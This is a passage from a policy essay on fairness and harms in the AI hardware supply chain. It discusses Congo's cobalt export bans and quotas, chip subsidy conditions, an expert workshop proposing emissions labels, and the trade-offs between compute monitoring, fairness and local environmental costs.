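Governments can also set conditions when they buy equipment. Electronics Watch, which monitors factories on behalf of public buyers, took up the case of migrant workers who had paid excessive recruitment fees to work at Cal-Comp, an electronics manufacturer in Thailand. In 2019 the company began to repay thousands of them. Repayment is better for workers than a stopped shipment, though this case involved one company and a problem that money could fix. A government that rents AI computing could ask the cloud company to give monitors the same access to the factories that build its servers.

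Conditions on chip subsidies apply to the factories a government pays for, but usually not to the mines or chemical plants that supply them. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing. Companies that asked for more than $150 million had to submit a child-care plan, and builders had to pay prevailing local wages. Recipients also had to limit their expansion in China.

The government can later remove such conditions. In August 2025 the Trump administration renegotiated Intel's award as part of a deal that gave the government about 10 per cent of the company. Intel reported that the new terms removed its construction milestones but kept restrictions on expansion in certain countries.

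### Congo's cobalt quotas

Producer countries can also use their position in the supply chain. Congo supplied about three-quarters of the world's mined cobalt before it began restricting exports in 2025. New America's *The DR Congo's Cobalt Power Move* describes the aim as ending a system in which refiners take the profits and Congolese miners bear the risk. Most cobalt goes into batteries and little is used for AI, so this is mainly an example of what a producer country can achieve.

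Congo banned cobalt exports in February 2025, after a glut pushed the price to about $10 a pound. Quotas replaced the ban that October. The IEA's *DRC ARECOMS Decision No. 004/2025* gives a limit of 96,600 tonnes for 2026, less than half of what Congo exported in 2024.

The price of cobalt hydroxide, the partly processed form that Congo mainly exports, more than quadrupled to a peak in April 2026 and then fell by almost half, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026). Congo banned cobalt exports again from 30 November 2026, and the regulator, ARECOMS, plans to review the ban after four months. The ban covers cobalt from both hand-dug and industrial mines (ABC News, *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for batteries*, 2026).

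The quotas had two weaknesses. Cobalt is mostly a by-product of copper, so mining companies kept producing it and their stockpiles grew. The regulator also took back any quota companies hadn't used by the end of June. SMM's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026) identifies this deadline as a major reason exports surged that month. ARECOMS itself says the price has been falling since June.

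Higher prices also don't guarantee higher revenue. Congo exported 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, about 42 per cent of the amount in the same months of 2024. To earn as much as before, it needed a price about 2.4 times as high. At four times the old price, export earnings would be about 70 per cent higher (0.42 × 4 = 1.7). At a little over twice the old price, they would be about the same or slightly lower. These multiples are relative to the low price before the first ban, so they make the policy look better than multiples of the average 2024 price would.

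Mining companies probably received much of the gain, because those with quotas could sell their reduced tonnage at the higher price. Congo based most quotas on past exports, and the largest went to CMOC of China, the Swiss company Glencore and Eurasian Resources Group. CMOC alone produced 57 per cent of Congo's cobalt in 2024, according to S&P Global (2025).

The state's share is less clear. In April 2026 the presidency expected large tax receipts (Africa Intelligence, *Kinshasa on verge of winning its bet on the cobalt market*, 2026). Three weeks later the president ordered an audit of mining revenues, warning that weak controls were costing the country money (SMM, *DRC President Orders Audit of Mining Revenues Amid Record Copper, Cobalt Exports*, 2026). The IMF (2026) attributes Congo's stronger external finances in 2025 to copper.

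The regulator itself controls 9,600 tonnes of the yearly quota. Jean-Pierre Okenda, a Congolese governance expert, told African Business that nobody knows how it calculates this "strategic quota" or who receives it. The unused quotas from early 2026 also went into the strategic quota (Mining Weekly, *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas*, 2026).

There is little sign that the people who dig cobalt by hand gained much. African Business reports that politically connected cooperatives sometimes take up to half of the miners' earnings, and that police and soldiers collect money at checkpoints on the road to Zambia. The head of the state company that buys hand-mined cobalt says the policy has brought fairer prices (S&P Global, *Congo's cobalt export restrictions boost prices, spur sustainable growth*, 2026). His company says it will keep buying during the new ban (allAfrica, *L'Entreprise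 générale du cobalt maintient ses achats auprès des exploitants artisanaux*, 2026). This should protect some miners' income if the company has the money and pays a fair price.

Congo clearly has power over the cobalt price, at least for a year or so. To help miners, it would also need to publish who gets the quotas and remove the illegal checkpoints. Its power may not last, because Indonesia can mine more cobalt and battery makers can switch to cobalt-free batteries.

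### What chip experts want

The August 2026 study by Arnez-Jordan and colleagues asked people in and around the chip industry what a fairer industry would look like. Eighteen experts (nine from industry, five from universities and four from policy) took part in a two-day workshop in Europe in early 2025. In small groups, they mapped problems in the supply chain, rated how likely and serious these were, imagined ideal futures and listed steps towards them. Four researchers then sorted the answers into nine kinds of problem and eleven kinds of recommendation.

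The experts' most concrete proposal was a label, like the nutrition labels on European food, that grades electronic devices from a green A to a red E on the emissions from making them. They also wanted agreements between chip-producing regions, more open chip designs, and funding to spread expertise to countries without a chip industry. The researchers suggest requiring the label before a device can be sold in a market. The seller would then have to get the figures from its suppliers, so the government wouldn't need authority over factories abroad.

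This would work only with reliable data. The two published estimates of emissions from making an NVIDIA H100 differ by more than a third, which could easily give the same card different grades. A label on consumer devices would also not cover the servers that AI companies buy, though public buyers could ask for it in their contracts.

The study is more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence of what would work or what affected people want. Most participants lived in Germany or elsewhere in Europe, and few were women. Sony and Infineon, which both make chips, helped organise the workshop. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals lack practical detail and still need to be weighed against their costs. They recommend repeating the exercise with workers and with communities near mines and factories.

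### When safety, security and fairness conflict

Barnett wants chip production to stay concentrated so that governments can monitor it. The workshop's experts saw the same concentration as a way to shut smaller countries out of AI. Both are right, because a country without chip factories depends on the goodwill of those that have them.

Giving every country a fab would be slow, expensive and bad for monitoring. A better compromise would guarantee poorer countries access to monitored data centres and a say in the rules. Barnett's proposed limits would still allow people to run existing models, but a cap on training would preserve the lead of the companies and countries that are ahead when it begins.

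Countries that build chip factories at home for security can bring the harm home along with the jobs. Micron's four planned memory fabs near Syracuse, New York, would destroy nearly 200 acres of wetland and could eventually need about 48 million gallons (180 million litres) of water a day. In 2024 Congress exempted some subsidised chip plants from federal environmental review so that companies could build them faster, which also gives neighbours fewer chances to object.

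The workshop's experts went further and argued that duplicating factories increases the industry's total footprint. That is true if the new fabs stand half empty, but they will probably run near capacity while chips are scarce, and a fab on a cleaner grid than Taiwan's could reduce emissions per chip.

Competition for minerals creates a similar conflict. A partnership signed in December 2025 gives American investors the first chance to bid for certain Congolese mining projects, according to ABC News. The United States could use the partnership to demand safer mines, but if it demands too much, Congo can turn to China.

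Slower growth in AI companies' demand for compute would help with both safety and fairness in some places. In PJM's region, it would give power generation time to catch up with demand and ease pressure on household bills. In the memory market, it would leave more capacity for phones. It would also help monitoring, because less untracked compute would accumulate while tamper-resistant tracking is developed. If that takes two years, the stock of untracked compute will grow about elevenfold at the present rate of 3.3 times a year, but only fourfold if compute doubles each year.

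Whether a limit on AI reduces these harms depends on what it restricts. Blocking new memory factories would slow AI but make phones even scarcer. Electricity demand could keep growing under a cap on training, because companies would still need chips to run models for customers. Limiting new data centres to what the local grid can supply would help electricity customers directly, but developers might build elsewhere unless other regions and countries adopted similar limits.
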